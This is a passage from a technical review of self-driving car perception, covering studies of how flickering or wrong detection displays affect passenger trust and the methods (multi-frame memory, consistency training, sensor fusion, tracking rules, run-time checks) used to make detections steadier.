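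The flicker may explain why trust did not rise in the second experiment, but the two experiments also differed in their participants, video length and traffic complexity. The evidence for a gain in awareness is also limited, because participants rated their own awareness. The researchers did not test whether participants would have spotted a hazard sooner.

A larger study found that a display can lower people's opinion of a car. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) divided 216 people into eight groups that all watched the same drive. The groups saw different combinations of three overlays: detected objects, predictions of what other road users would do, and the car's planned path. The prediction for a pedestrian was a coloured circle above the head, which was yellow if the network's output did not clearly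 indicate whether the person meant to cross.

The predictions had the clearest effect. Participants rated how well the car recognized all pedestrians at 5.65 out of 7 without predictions and 4.51 with them. With predictions, they also found the ride more mentally demanding (12.4 versus 9.9 on a 20-point scale) and rated the steering slightly worse, although the driving was identical. Colley and colleagues suggest that viewers compared the circles with their own guesses about each pedestrian and rated the car lower overall when the two disagreed.

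The researchers interpret the higher ratings without predictions as overtrust, meaning trust that exceeds a system's reliability. The experiment cannot establish this because it had no automated driving system whose reliability could be measured. The networks that produced the object and pedestrian overlays did not control the car in the video, and the researchers drew the vehicle predictions and planned path by hand. The results show that visible errors lower people's ratings, but not which ratings were more accurate.

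### Three days of commuting

First impressions of a display could fade as people get used to it, so Jansen and colleagues showed 50 people in the United States six eight-minute drives through Ulm, one each morning and evening for three days. The display showed vehicles in blue, people and cyclists in red, and signs in yellow, with icons above pedestrians to indicate whether they were likely to cross.

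| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.78 | 3.92 |

Felt safety also rose, from 0.94 on the first day to 1.60 on the third, on a scale from −3 to +3. Mental workload did not change significantly.

The comments were less favourable than the averages. Half of the participants left comments, and 10 of these 25 people complained about wrong or unreliable overlays. One objected that the icon "changed too much on a single pedestrian", and another that the car had mistaken a statue for a person. Nine people complained about clutter or flashing, and one of them reported headaches. The researchers had already removed some of the flicker by deleting near-duplicate boxes, so raw output could have been worse. Participants ranked the vehicle overlay first. The researchers attribute this to its reliability, because much of the criticism concerned the flickering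 pedestrian icons.

Jansen and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure to such displays can build trust, but all 50 participants saw the overlays. Trust might have risen just as much without them, because six drives in a row ended without a crash. In an earlier simulator study they cite, trust stayed level over five days of automated driving, which suggests that familiarity alone does not always raise it. However, that study used a different setup, so it cannot replace a comparison group. Higher trust is also not necessarily better calibrated. On the third evening, one participant wrote that the car had failed to detect many lights, people and bicycles, yet average trust was higher that day than on the first.

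### When the car announces its mistakes

Two other experiments controlled the errors more precisely, but used spoken or written messages instead of a picture of surrounding road users. Omeiza and colleagues had 39 people take three automated rides of about four minutes each in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. A voice announced what the car had detected and why it was stopping or moving.

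On one ride the announcements were vague, with "vehicle" for a bicycle or a van and "road user" for a pedestrian. On the other two they were specific. One of these rides had 1 wrong announcement out of 22, and the other had 12 out of 24, for instance when a pedestrian was announced as a cyclist. The car drove safely on all three rides. Participants rated their feelings on a 7-point scale and could press a button when they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

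| Announcements | Felt safety | Anxiety | Urge to take over | Button presses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.3 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.6 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.9 |

Passengers were significantly more anxious when half the announcements were wrong than on either of the other rides. Their urge to take over was significantly higher only when compared with the vague ride. So mistakes that did not affect the driving were enough to make passengers anxious, although some were reassured that the car still stopped for the right things.

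The paper's abstract also claims that hiding errors behind vague announcements made passengers feel less safe, but the results do not support this. Passengers felt almost equally safe on the vague ride and the ride with one error, and the difference between the vague ride and the ride with 12 errors was not significant. The paper also gives inconsistent error rates for the vague ride, so the experiment does not show how passengers feel when a known number of errors is hidden from them.

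Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in *What Did My Car Say?*, a study in which 232 people watched short simulated drives online. Each person saw nine situations in three versions. The car correctly explained what it was doing and why in one version, gave the wrong reason in another, and misstated both the action and the reason in the third. The explanations appeared as text on the dashboard and as speech, and the driving was identical in all three versions.

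Errors lowered every rating, including comfort with relying on the car and confidence in its driving ability. More serious errors lowered ratings further, especially when participants saw a greater risk of harm. The participants were young, with an average age of 23.6, and a car misstating its own action is a stranger error than a display showing a van as a bus.

The closest evidence on phantom detections comes from a 2022 study by Woide and colleagues. According to a summary by Jansen and colleagues, a bird's-eye picture of detected vehicles builds trust only if people can check it against the road, and displaying vehicles that do not exist undermines trust. Viewers can easily notice a phantom by looking out of the window and finding the lane empty, but a missed pedestrian is harder to notice because they have to see the person first and then realize that the person is missing from the screen.

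None of these experiments varied jitter alone. Some changed the accuracy of messages, and others compared drives with different overlays, where flicker appeared alongside wrong labels, missed objects and bright colours. The idea that jitter lowers confidence is therefore an inference from studies of detection errors and uncertainty displays, supported by comments from people who disliked flicker. A direct test would show the same drive several times with the same objects and labels, and change only how much the objects shake.

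The participants in these experiments also acted as passengers, so their ratings do not show how quickly a supervising driver would take over, or whether a shaking display would make that driver watch the road more closely or look at the screen more.

### Should a display hide the doubt?

Researchers disagree about how much of this unsteadiness people should see. In 2021, Colley and colleagues defended flicker as a way to show what a car can actually recognize. In their 2022 study, they argued that displays should include uncertainty until the technology is mature, and that this could teach the public about the technology's limits. They thought manufacturers were unlikely to offer such displays to customers because the displays would expose the system's weaknesses.

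Smoothing removes useful information. Suppose a display shows whichever label was most common in the last ten frames. An object labelled "cyclist" in six frames and "pedestrian" in four then looks the same as one labelled "cyclist" in all ten, even though the first needs closer attention. Smoothing can also delay changes on the screen, as it does in tracking. People may also not question a display that looks certain. Kaufman and colleagues cite research in which non-experts tended to overlook errors in an AI system's explanations and believed the system even when it was wrong.

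Flicker on the display is a poor measure of danger. A person whom the system never detects causes no flicker, and a statue that the network labels "pedestrian" in every frame looks steady. Most visible flicker is also harmless. If objects flicker 100 times an hour and one flicker in 10,000 precedes an error that requires the driver to act (both figures are invented), the driver will see one useful flicker every 100 hours on average, and by then most drivers will have stopped paying attention to flicker.

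This is a strong argument against using raw flicker to warn a supervising driver, but it does not justify hiding uncertainty altogether. The comments in Jansen and colleagues' study are consistent with this view. Participants asked for simpler pictures and control over the level of detail, while the researchers insisted that a dislike of flicker was no reason to leave uncertainty out.

### Options between a raw and a smoothed picture

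A display can keep the picture steady and show uncertainty separately. Colley and colleagues describe two experiments from 2013 that tried this with drivers. Beller and colleagues displayed a simple face-like or human-like symbol when the system reached its limits. Drivers then took over with more time left before a collision and trusted the system more. Helldin and colleagues used bars to show how well the car could drive itself. Their drivers also took over sooner but trusted the system less.

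The two studies had conflicting results on trust but consistent results on takeovers, which matter more for a driver who has to supervise. Lower trust may even be desirable if the system is unreliable. However, the symbol and the bars warned about the system as a whole and did not show which object was causing the uncertainty.

A warning can also work without a screen. Kunze and colleagues conveyed uncertainty with a vibrating seat and a strip of light at the edge of the driver's vision, because watching the instrument panel adds to the driver's workload. According to Omeiza and colleagues, this lowered workload and improved takeovers. The warning would still need a sensible threshold, or it would go off as often as the raw picture flickers.

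The display can also use broader labels. If the system alternates between "pedestrian" and "bicyclist" for someone pushing a bicycle, the display can show a steady "road user", which is correct in every frame. In Omeiza and colleagues' experiment, passengers were no more anxious with vague terms than with nearly error-free specific ones, and one passenger felt that the car understood its surroundings better. Others found the vague announcements hard to understand. Broader labels also don't correct missed objects or phantom detections.

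In the first of their 2021 experiments, Colley and colleagues found that the windscreen overlay was less mentally demanding than the tablet, where viewers had to match each object on the screen to one on the road. But existing windscreen displays are small. The researchers cite a Volkswagen display whose virtual picture measures 217 by 88 millimetres, far too small to mark every road user. An overlay also has to line up exactly with the real object, so position jitter would be more obvious than on a tablet.

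A display could also show the car's planned actions, as several of Jansen and colleagues' participants requested. A driver could then check whether a stop is planned, however the car has labelled the object ahead. In Tempe, such a display would have shown a path past the pedestrian, with no stop for her, until about a second before impact, but it would have helped only an operator who was looking at it.

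The evidence on trust is mixed. In the 2022 experiment, trust was lower with the planned path on the screen (3.11 out of 5) than without it (3.54), but a 2024 study cited by Jansen and colleagues found that showing paths increased trust. Neither result shows whether a supervising driver would notice a bad plan in time to correct it.

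## Which changes to training and sensors make detections steadier?

Engineers can steady the car's list of objects by giving the detector more frames, training it differently, letting it report obstacles without classifying them, or adding sensors. Smoothing the display does not make the list any steadier.

### Several frames as input

A detector that works on a single frame may have only three lidar points or a blurred patch of pixels to determine whether a pedestrian is there. Many newer detectors also use a memory of earlier frames, usually stored as features, the intermediate numbers that a network computes before it proposes any box. Features preserve weak evidence that a confidence threshold would discard.

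The car has moved since it recorded the memory, so the software first has to shift the old features. If p is the car's position and R its rotation, a stationary point x from the earlier frame now lies, as seen from the car, at

x′ = R_new⁻¹ · (R_old·x + p_old − p_new)

*ExQuery* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts each remembered box for the car's own movement. It shifts the box's centre, turns its heading and velocity to match, and leaves its size unchanged. For example, if a parked van is 20 metres ahead and the car drives two metres straight towards it, the centre of the van's box moves to 18 metres ahead.

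The formula works only for stationary objects. An oncoming car at 20 metres per second moves two metres in a tenth of a second, so its shifted features end up two metres from its new position. *OnlineBEV* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with a network that subtracts the old features from the new ones on a grid seen from above. Stationary objects largely cancel out, and what remains indicates movement. The network learns to use this difference to find the features in the old grid that belong in each current cell. It then merges old and new features into a single memory, which it updates with every frame.

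On nuScenes, the full system achieved a nuScenes detection score (NDS) of 51.9 per cent, compared with 41.9 per cent for the same detector using a single frame, and needed about 7 per cent more computation. Nearly half of this gain came from better velocity estimates, which are hard to make from a single image because it contains almost no information about speed. The average velocity error fell from 0.76 to 0.28 metres per second.

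A simple memory of this kind bridges only short gaps. If each update keeps 80 per cent of the old memory and takes 20 per cent from the new frame, 51 per cent of the evidence for a pedestrian is left after three hidden frames. After 36 frames, the time a passing pedestrian spent behind the van in the earlier example, only 0.03 per cent is left. Real networks set the share separately for each place, and some keep individual objects instead of a blend. *ForeSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2025) stores the most confident objects from several past frames with forecasts of their movement, so the detector can look for a hidden car where it should reappear. Its mAP rose from 0.361 without past frames to 0.419 with one and 0.466 with four, but going from four to eight added only 0.001.

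The same memory preserves mistakes. With the 80 per cent rule, a reflection that lasts five frames builds up to two thirds of its full strength, and a third of full strength remains three frames after it has gone. *Cyclic Refiner* (2024) reports that merging past features can add false positives and hide objects that a single frame would have revealed. Its method uses the latest detections to suppress background features before storing them, which raised one detector's mAP from 0.370 to 0.398. However, a phantom among those detections would presumably survive the filter.

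Sun and colleagues also reduce the effect of a wrong label on later frames by storing a weighted mixture of each object's most likely classes instead of a single label. The lower the confidence score, the more of this mixture their system replaces with a neutral value. An object that scored 0.5 for cyclist and 0.3 for pedestrian therefore enters the next frame as an uncertain mixture of both.

Old errors may matter less than current ones. *OccStress* (2025) tested networks that forecast which parts of the surrounding space will be occupied. Corrupting the current input reduced their accuracy by 17 to 23 per cent, while corrupting the earliest input that they all used reduced it by at most 1.2 per cent. The networks' memory therefore could not make up for a bad current frame. Koh and colleagues found the same limit when they simulated occlusions in the camera images. Their system's mAP fell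 from 44.4 to 35.6, and that of an older system, SOLOFusion, fell further, from 42.7 to 29.7, although it used 17 frames.

These scores measure only accuracy. For lidar, Wang and colleagues also measured steadiness, using the Stability Index (SI) they proposed. Giving the CenterPoint detector four frames instead of one raised its accuracy for vehicles by 2.1 points and its SI by 1.2. For pedestrians, accuracy rose by 5.9 points and SI by 3.3. Merging the frames takes considerably more computation on every drive.

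### Training for consistency

An ordinary training penalty compares each box with the true one, frame by frame. A box 20 centimetres too far forward costs the same as one 20 centimetres too far back. If the detector alternates between the two, a parked car seems to lurch, but the penalty is no higher than for a constant offset. Prediction Consistency Learning, or PCL, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds a penalty for the alternation itself. Each training step works as follows:

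1. The software picks a frame and a second frame at random from up to n frames before or after it. With n = 0, both are the same frame.
2. It flips, rotates and rescales each frame separately, so that even two copies of one frame look different to the network.
3. The detector processes both. The software matches its boxes to the true boxes and uses the labelled object numbers to pair the two boxes for each object.
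4. It undoes the flips, rotations and scaling, so that it can compare the boxes.
5. It calculates each box's errors relative to the true box, as seen from the object. The object's own movement between the frames therefore drops out.
6. It penalizes the difference between the two sets of errors.

For N paired objects, the added penalty is

L = (1 ÷ N) × Σ [(e_c − e_c′)² + |e_l − e_l′| + |e_e − e_e′| + |e_h − e_h′|]

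where e_c is 1 minus the confidence score and the other errors concern location, size (extent) and heading. The prime marks the second frame. A car whose box is 20 centimetres too far forward in both frames adds nothing. If the second box is 20 centimetres too far back, the location term is 0.4. The ordinary penalty stays in force, since otherwise the detector could satisfy the new one by being wrong in the same way every time.

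Wang and colleagues took a fully trained CenterPoint and trained it for five more passes through the data, with and without PCL:

| Version | Vehicles: accuracy | Vehicles: SI | Pedestrians: accuracy | Pedestrians: SI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 73.7 | 80.5 | 69.5 | 68.4 |
| Extra training without PCL | 73.7 | 80.9 | 69.6 | 68.4 |
| PCL, n = 0 | 75.6 | 85.4 | 70.2 | 71.9 |
| PCL, n = 16 | 74.5 | 86.0 | 67.8 | 73.1 |

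Training on two altered copies of the same frame (n = 0) accounts for nearly nine tenths of the gain in stability for vehicle detections, and it also raises accuracy. Pairing frames up to 16 apart adds a little more stability but lowers accuracy, which for pedestrians falls below the original level. The researchers attribute this drop to forcing the same output for an object that can look quite different after such an interval. A developer who cares about detecting pedestrians therefore has little reason to pair different frames.

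The penalty on confidence scores helped most, raising the SI for vehicles from 80.9 to 84.0 on its own. The heading penalty did not help. Adding more random alterations to the training data without penalizing inconsistent outputs raised the SI by at most 0.3.

PCL adds no computation while the car is driving, but the gain depends on the detector. DSVT, which was already steadier, improved by only 0.9 points for vehicles and 1.4 for pedestrians, with accuracy almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a car with the steadier detector brakes or steers better.

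### Better training data

Consistency training cannot teach a network about objects that are missing from its data. A company with many cars on the road can search their recordings for such objects. Miller, in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, describes Tesla's "data engine", in which engineers identify situations the system handles badly, collect similar recordings from customers' cars, retrain the network and send it back to the cars. By 2019 Tesla could draw on over a billion miles driven with Autopilot-equipped cars, and Waymo on about 10 million. A recording may be worth collecting because a detection flickered, or because the driver braked for something the software had not reported. But the search works only if something in the recording marks it as unusual, and people or software still have to label the results.

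Engineers can also add scenes that caused phantoms, such as the shadow of an overpass, and label them as empty. Both kinds of examples train the network to use details that distinguish similar things. They also shift its predictions toward whatever is more common in the training data, which matters when those details are missing. In the earlier example, a faint upright shape on a crosswalk was three times as likely to come from a person as from a shadow. The network would reject that shape only if its training data contained more than three such shadows for every person on a crosswalk. It would then also reject real pedestrians who look equally faint. Such data therefore works best for objects that the sensors record clearly.

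Software can label all these recordings afterwards, when it can also use later frames. It can give a parked van its full length even in frames that show only its rear doors, and can fill a gap between two sightings of a cyclist. Wang and colleagues tested one such system, CTRL, on the output of a detector that already used 16 frames. CTRL raised the SI from 89.9 to 93.4 overall, and from 83.2 to 89.4 for objects more than 50 metres away, but heading barely improved.

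A moving car cannot use this method because it would have to wait for future frames, so its detector can only learn from the labels the method produces. Like human labels, these can include boxes for people entirely hidden behind a van, which can teach a single-frame detector to report phantoms. Marking such boxes as hidden and leaving them out of the training penalty avoids this.

Human labels contain mistakes too. Random errors of a few centimetres in box placement largely average out over thousands of examples, but the network learns a habit that annotators share, such as always including a truck's wing mirrors. To find individual mistakes, engineers can have people recheck the labels that differ strongly from a trained network's predictions. This takes much less work than checking every label, but it misses mistakes that the network has learned to repeat.

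### Obstacles without names

Even a large dataset will not contain every object that can fall off a truck. With an occupancy grid, the car does not need to recognize them. The grid divides the space around the car into small cubes, and the network estimates whether each one is occupied. Most such networks also estimate a class, but they can still mark the space as occupied when an object, such as an overturned trailer, fits none of the classes. *Occupancy Learning with Spatiotemporal Memory* (2025) notes that the grid also describes shape and height in more detail than a map seen from above.

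The drawback is the number of cubes. A space 80 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6.4 metres high contains 640,000 cubes with 40-centimetre sides. Halving the sides multiplies the number by eight, and a 20-centimetre cube is still far wider than the chains that Waymo's cars hit. A cube also has no identity or velocity, so the software has to group cubes and track them to predict where an object is going. In Tempe, a grid would have shown something in the road, which the car had already detected, but the grid alone would not have shown that the object was crossing.

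Occupancy grids also flicker. *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025) measures how many cubes change between consecutive frames, separately for moving and stationary objects, and adds a module that links the frames to reduce the flicker. Past frames improve accuracy too. Koh and colleagues' network, which has a memory, scored a mean IoU of 45.9 per cent, against 40.8 for a different network that used one frame. Steam can still cause phantom detections because it also fills cubes.

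An open-vocabulary detector still names objects, but its list of names is not fixed in advance. It has learned from images paired with text, so it can compare part of an image with any phrase, and engineers can add "fallen ladder" to the list without retraining it. Having more possible names can also make the labels change more often. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* found that, in drone footage, one such network changed its label on 30 per cent of image points between consecutive sampled frames, and on 26 per cent after the researchers corrected for the drone's movement. The rate may be different for roads seen from a car, but the result suggests using such labels to predict what an obstacle might do, and leaving the grid or another detector to decide whether something is there.

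### When a second sensor helps

A second sensor reduces errors if it fails at different moments from the first. Take a camera and a lidar that each miss an object in 5 per cent of frames and each report a phantom in 1 per cent. If their errors are independent, the result depends on how the software combines them:

| Rule | Missed objects | Phantom detections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor alone | 5% | 1% |
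| Report if either detects it | 0.25% | 2% |
| Report only if both detect it | 9.75% | 0.01% |

The first way of combining them imports every phantom from both sensors, and the second imports every miss. Neither rule improves both columns.

Errors are close to independent when they have different physical causes. A low sun blinds the camera and leaves the lidar almost unaffected, while glass misleads the lidar more than the radar. Fog weakens both camera and lidar, and a statue has a human shape in both. If p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between misses, both sensors miss the object with a probability of

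p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If two sensors each make errors 5 per cent of the time, a correlation of only 0.2 between their errors raises the chance that both are wrong at once from 0.25 to 1.2 per cent. Separate sensors can also share errors if their networks learned from the same faulty labels.

Most recent systems merge the features of all sensors in one network, which learns how much weight to give each. The network can then combine a faint lidar echo with a faint image when neither would pass a threshold alone. But it may also learn to rely on a sensor that is usually right, and keep relying on it when it fails. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) demonstrated this in *RAF*, using recordings made in real rain, fog and snow. In scenes where weather had completely covered the camera's view, adding the camera to two detectors that used lidar and radar lowered the average precision of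 one from 59.0 to 55.6 and of the other from 38.8 to 25.4.

To fix this, the researchers gave the network a second output that rates each part of the image from 0 (useless) to 1 (reliable). The network multiplies the image features by 0.2 + 0.8 × this rating, so a snow-covered patch rated 0 keeps a fifth of its weight. To train the ratings, the researchers marked whole images as clean, partly covered or fully covered, and taught the network to check how well image features agree with lidar and radar features at the same spot. With the ratings, the two detectors scored 59.0 and 38.4 when the camera was covered, about the same as without a camera. Across all weather, the better detector improved from 77.5 to 82.0. When the network learned the ratings without this guidance, it did worse than with no ratings. Together, the camera and the ratings doubled the computation and cut the speed from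 5.4 to 4.2 frames per second, too slow for a car that needs 10.

### Can cameras do it alone?

Tesla made its case for using cameras without lidar at an event in April 2019. Miller recounts that Elon Musk called lidar "a fool's errand", and that Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, argued that people drive with their eyes and that road builders design signs, lights and markings to be seen. In Karpathy's view, lidar was a crutch that gave a false sense of progress. There was also a commercial argument that cheaper equipment would put more cars on the road, which would collect more data. Tesla's equipment added perhaps $2,000 to a car, while a Waymo could carry more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computers. The blocked-camera results also give Tesla's position some technical support, because they show that an extra sensor can make a detector worse.

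The case against it begins with distance. Two cameras a distance B apart can estimate depth from how far an object shifts between their images. If f is the focal length in pixels and δ the error in measuring the shift, the error at distance Z is about

Z² · δ ÷ (f · B)

With two cameras 30 centimetres apart, a focal length of 2,000 pixels and an error of a quarter of a pixel, the distance estimate is off by 17 centimetres at 20 metres and by over 4 metres at 100 metres. A lidar is typically off by a few centimetres at either distance. A camera can also estimate distance by comparing frames over time, but this takes longer. Miller gives the example of a stopped car just beyond the crest of a hill, where lidar measures the distance at once.

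Methods that use only cameras score far below those that use lidar on the public nuScenes leaderboard. *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025) reports that the best camera-only method ranked 75th of 338, and that the first 67 all used lidar. Koh and colleagues' camera-only system reached an mAP of 55.8 on the test set, while *SARFusion* (2026) reached 72.5 with cameras and lidar. Part of this gap reflects the scoring, which counts a box as wrong if its centre is too far from the true one, so a camera-only system can lose points for a distant car that it detected but placed three metres too far away.

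For poor visibility, Park and colleagues provide the most useful measurements, although they did not test cameras alone. These are average precisions for cars:

| Detector and sensors | Clear weather | Fog | Rain | Heavy snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRN: camera, radar | 39.9 | 66.3 | 40.0 | 40.4 |
| CRN: camera, radar, lidar | 71.1 | 87.1 | 67.1 | 49.1 |
| L4DR: radar, lidar | 76.8 | 89.7 | 78.2 | 53.8 |
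| L4DR with RAF: camera, radar, lidar | 82.0 | 93.9 | 82.6 | 60.4 |

The columns come from different drives, so only scores within the same column can be compared. The different drives are probably also why scores are higher in fog than in clear weather. Lidar helped CRN in all four conditions, but its advantage shrank from 31 points in clear weather to 9 in heavy snow. Even a car with lidar would have to slow down or stop in such snow. Adding the camera improved L4DR's scores in every column once the network could identify which parts of the image to ignore. How a system combines its sensors seems to matter most in fog, where *SARFusion* led its strongest competitor by 7.8 points, compared with 0.8 in clear conditions.

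Crash records are weaker evidence. Miller cites two fatal crashes, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas failed to detect white trailers against a bright sky. But Tesla did not begin to remove radar until 2021, so these cars were not relying on cameras alone. He also cites Tesla's robotaxi trial in Austin, which had three crashes in roughly 7,000 miles in its first month, but so few crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 800 miles to one per 11,000. Waymo's record is much better, but its cars differ from Tesla's in their maps, software and operating areas as well as their sensors. Tesla's crashes in fog and glare show that its cameras can fail in those conditions, but not how many of those crashes lidar would have prevented.

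The cost argument against lidar is much weaker than it was in 2019. An early automotive lidar cost about $75,000 in 2007, but by 2020 its maker sold units for around $500 in large volumes. Miller cites industry projections that a full set of sensors, including several lidars, may add $2,000 to $3,000 to the cost of a car by 2030, about what Tesla's cameras and computer added in 2019.

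## What can tracking rules and run-time checks correct after detection?

Even a well-trained detector with several sensors misses objects and reports phantoms. Tracking software can correct some of these errors by comparing frames, and separate run-time checks can warn the car about others.

### How many detections make a track?

A tracker usually holds back a new track until the detector has found the object in at least M of the last N frames. The strictest version requires M detections in a row. With M = 3 at 10 frames per second, the third detection comes 0.2 seconds after the first. A car at 30 metres per second (67 mph) travels 6 metres in that time, which leaves it 6 metres less to brake if the object is a real pedestrian.

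The rule works well against phantoms that occur at random. If a phantom appears at a given spot in 1 per cent of frames, independently each time, only one in 10,000 will also appear in the next two frames. But shadows and reflections can persist across frames, and so can the phantoms they cause. If each of these phantoms has an 80 per cent chance of reappearing in the next frame (an invented figure), 64 per cent will reach a third frame and pass. Raising M to 20 would stop nearly all of them, but it would delay the confirmation of every real object by 1.9 seconds, or 57 metres at the same speed, and would still let through a shadow that the detector reported for three seconds.

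Requiring consecutive detections also makes it hard for a flickering object to get a track. These are the chances that an object gets one within five frames, if its detections are independent:

| Rule | Pedestrian detected in 60% of frames | Phantom detected in 10% of frames |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 in a row | 39% | 0.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 68% | 0.9% |

*ModTrack* (2026) describes a compromise in which a missed frame lowers an object's count of detections by one instead of resetting it to zero. Suppose an object needs a count of three to get a track, and the detector finds it in two frames, misses it in the third, then finds it in every later frame. The object gets its track in the fifth frame, whereas a reset would delay it to the sixth.

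Published trackers differ widely in how quickly they start and delete tracks. *SWTrack* (2024) starts a track after two detections and deletes it after four frames without a detection. *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) requires at least five detections and half a second to confirm a track, during which a car at 30 metres per second would travel 15 metres. It deletes an unconfirmed track after 0.2 seconds without a detection but keeps a confirmed one for 0.5 seconds.

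*SWTrack* also keeps several possible ways of matching recent detections to tracks and can revise an earlier match when later frames contradict it. This gives the prediction software a more accurate history, although the car may already have acted on the wrong match.

### A lower threshold for objects already tracked

Many trackers require more evidence to start a track than to keep it, a principle called hysteresis. In an earlier example, an object whose confidence score averaged 0.58 fell below a threshold of 0.5 about every two seconds. If the tracker starts tracks at 0.5 but continues them with any matching detection above 0.4, the object drops out only about once every ten minutes. A phantom that always scores 0.45 still gets no track, but one that scores above 0.5 for long enough to start a track will now last longer.

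The same principle can apply to the number of detections. In *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025), a track needs a higher number of recent detections to enter the tracker's output than to stay there.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *ByteTrack*, used low-scoring detections in a similar way. For each frame, their tracker works as follows:

1. It predicts where each tracked object's box should now be.
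2. It matches these predictions to detections that score above 0.6, by overlap or appearance.
3. It tries to match the remaining tracks to the low-scoring detections by overlap alone, because a blurred or half-hidden object's appearance is unreliable.
4. It discards any low-scoring detection that fits no track, and starts new tracks only from high-scoring ones.
5. It remembers unmatched tracks for 30 frames but does not report them.

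A pedestrian whose score drops from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.1 as someone walks in front can therefore keep the same track. On MOT17, a benchmark of pedestrian videos, ByteTrack took first place at the time, with a MOTA of 80.3 and a HOTA of 63.1, at 30 frames per second. The researchers also compared its matching method with SORT, a simpler tracker, on validation footage from MOT17 and from the driving dataset BDD100K:

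| Footage and method | MOTA | Identity switches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MOT17: SORT | 74.6 | 291 |
| MOT17: ByteTrack | 76.6 | 159 |
| BDD100K: SORT | 30.9 | 10,067 |
| BDD100K: ByteTrack, matching by overlap | 39.4 | 27,902 |
| BDD100K: ByteTrack, matching first by appearance | 45.5 | 9,140 |

(For BDD100K, MOTA is an average over the classes.) In the driving videos, matching by overlap nearly tripled the identity switches. The camera moves with the car and the labelled frames are far apart in time, so an object's box may not overlap its previous position. Zhang and colleagues found that the Kalman filter failed on this footage and left it out of their method, but SORT still used it. The improvement on BDD100K therefore doesn't show how much the low-scoring detections contributed. A car that tracks objects in metres and subtracts its own movement avoids part of the overlap problem.

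*ByteTrackV2* (2023) later extended the idea to cover 3D boxes as well as image boxes. *Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024) describes a similar method in SimpleTrack, a 3D tracker that can use a low-scoring detection to keep a track from being deleted. The paper notes that the most common rule is still to delete a track after a set number of misses.

### Combining class labels over time

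A tracker can also combine an object's labels from several frames into one belief about its class. The usual method is Bayes' rule:

P(class | labels) ∝ P(class) × P(label₁ | class) × P(label₂ | class) × …

Suppose a classifier knows three classes, vehicle, bicycle and other. It is right 60 per cent of the time, and its errors are split equally between the two wrong classes, with 20 per cent each. Before the first frame, all three classes are equally likely. The classifier then gives one object these five labels:

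| Frame | Label | Vehicle | Other | Bicycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | vehicle | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | other | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| 3 | vehicle | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| 4 | bicycle | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | vehicle | 82% | 9% | 9% |

For the last row, the product is 0.6³ × 0.2² = 0.00864 for vehicle and 0.6 × 0.2⁴ = 0.00096 for each of the other two classes. Dividing the vehicle product by the sum of all three gives 0.00864 ÷ 0.01056 ≈ 0.82. The label changes four times, but no class ever becomes more likely than vehicle.

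The calculation assumes that, for a given true class, an error in one frame does not change the chance of an error in the next. Real errors tend to persist, just as missed detections do. If the five labels carry only as much information as two independent ones, the odds of vehicle against either other class fall from 9 to 1 to about 9^0.4, or 2.4 to 1, and the probability of vehicle falls from 82 to 55 per cent.

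Repeated errors can also increase the probability the system assigns to the wrong class. If the classifier labels a pedestrian with a bicycle as "bicycle" in five frames in a row, the formula gives a 99 per cent probability of bicycle, although the correct class of the three is "other". An identity switch causes similar trouble because it gives one object the class probabilities built up from another's labels. The software therefore needs to allow for uncertainty about the class, and to keep the object's movement history regardless of class, as Uber's software did after the Tempe crash.

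### Rules that flag suspicious output

Some errors produce output that is physically implausible, such as a car that vanishes for a tenth of a second. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, wrote short programs, called model assertions, that raise an alarm when this happens. They took 50 random alarms from each check and examined them by hand:

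| Check | What triggers an alarm | Alarms with a detector error, out of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flicker | an object disappears and soon returns | 48 |
| Appear | an object is present only briefly | 44 |
| Multibox | three vehicles' boxes overlap heavily | 50 |
| Agreement | a lidar box matches no camera box | 49 |

In the other eight flicker and appear alarms, the detector was correct, but the software that links boxes between frames made a mistake, so only one of the 200 alarms was entirely false. The checks also caught errors with high confidence scores, which a search for uncertain detections would miss.

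These results probably overstate how well the checks would work in a self-driving car. The flicker and appear checks were tested on night video from a street camera, using a detector that was trained on still images and had an mAP of only 34.4 out of 100. A better detector would make fewer errors, so a larger share of the vanishing objects would really have gone behind something rather than been missed by the detector. Kang and colleagues also did not count the errors that triggered no alarm, and they could not use these two checks on the nuScenes driving data because its frames were half a second apart.

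A phantom that stays in view without a gap passes the flicker check, the appear check and a confirmation rule. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes Fixy, a tool built to find such errors. Fixy learns from labelled drives which sizes and speeds are normal for each class, then ranks tracks by how unusual they are. A truck whose box keeps changing volume would rank high. The researchers first removed every error that the simpler checks had caught. Across five scenes, 82 per cent of Fixy's ten highest-ranked tracks per scene were real errors, against 42 per cent when the researchers looked for uncertain detections instead. Some of the errors had confidence scores of up to 95 per cent.

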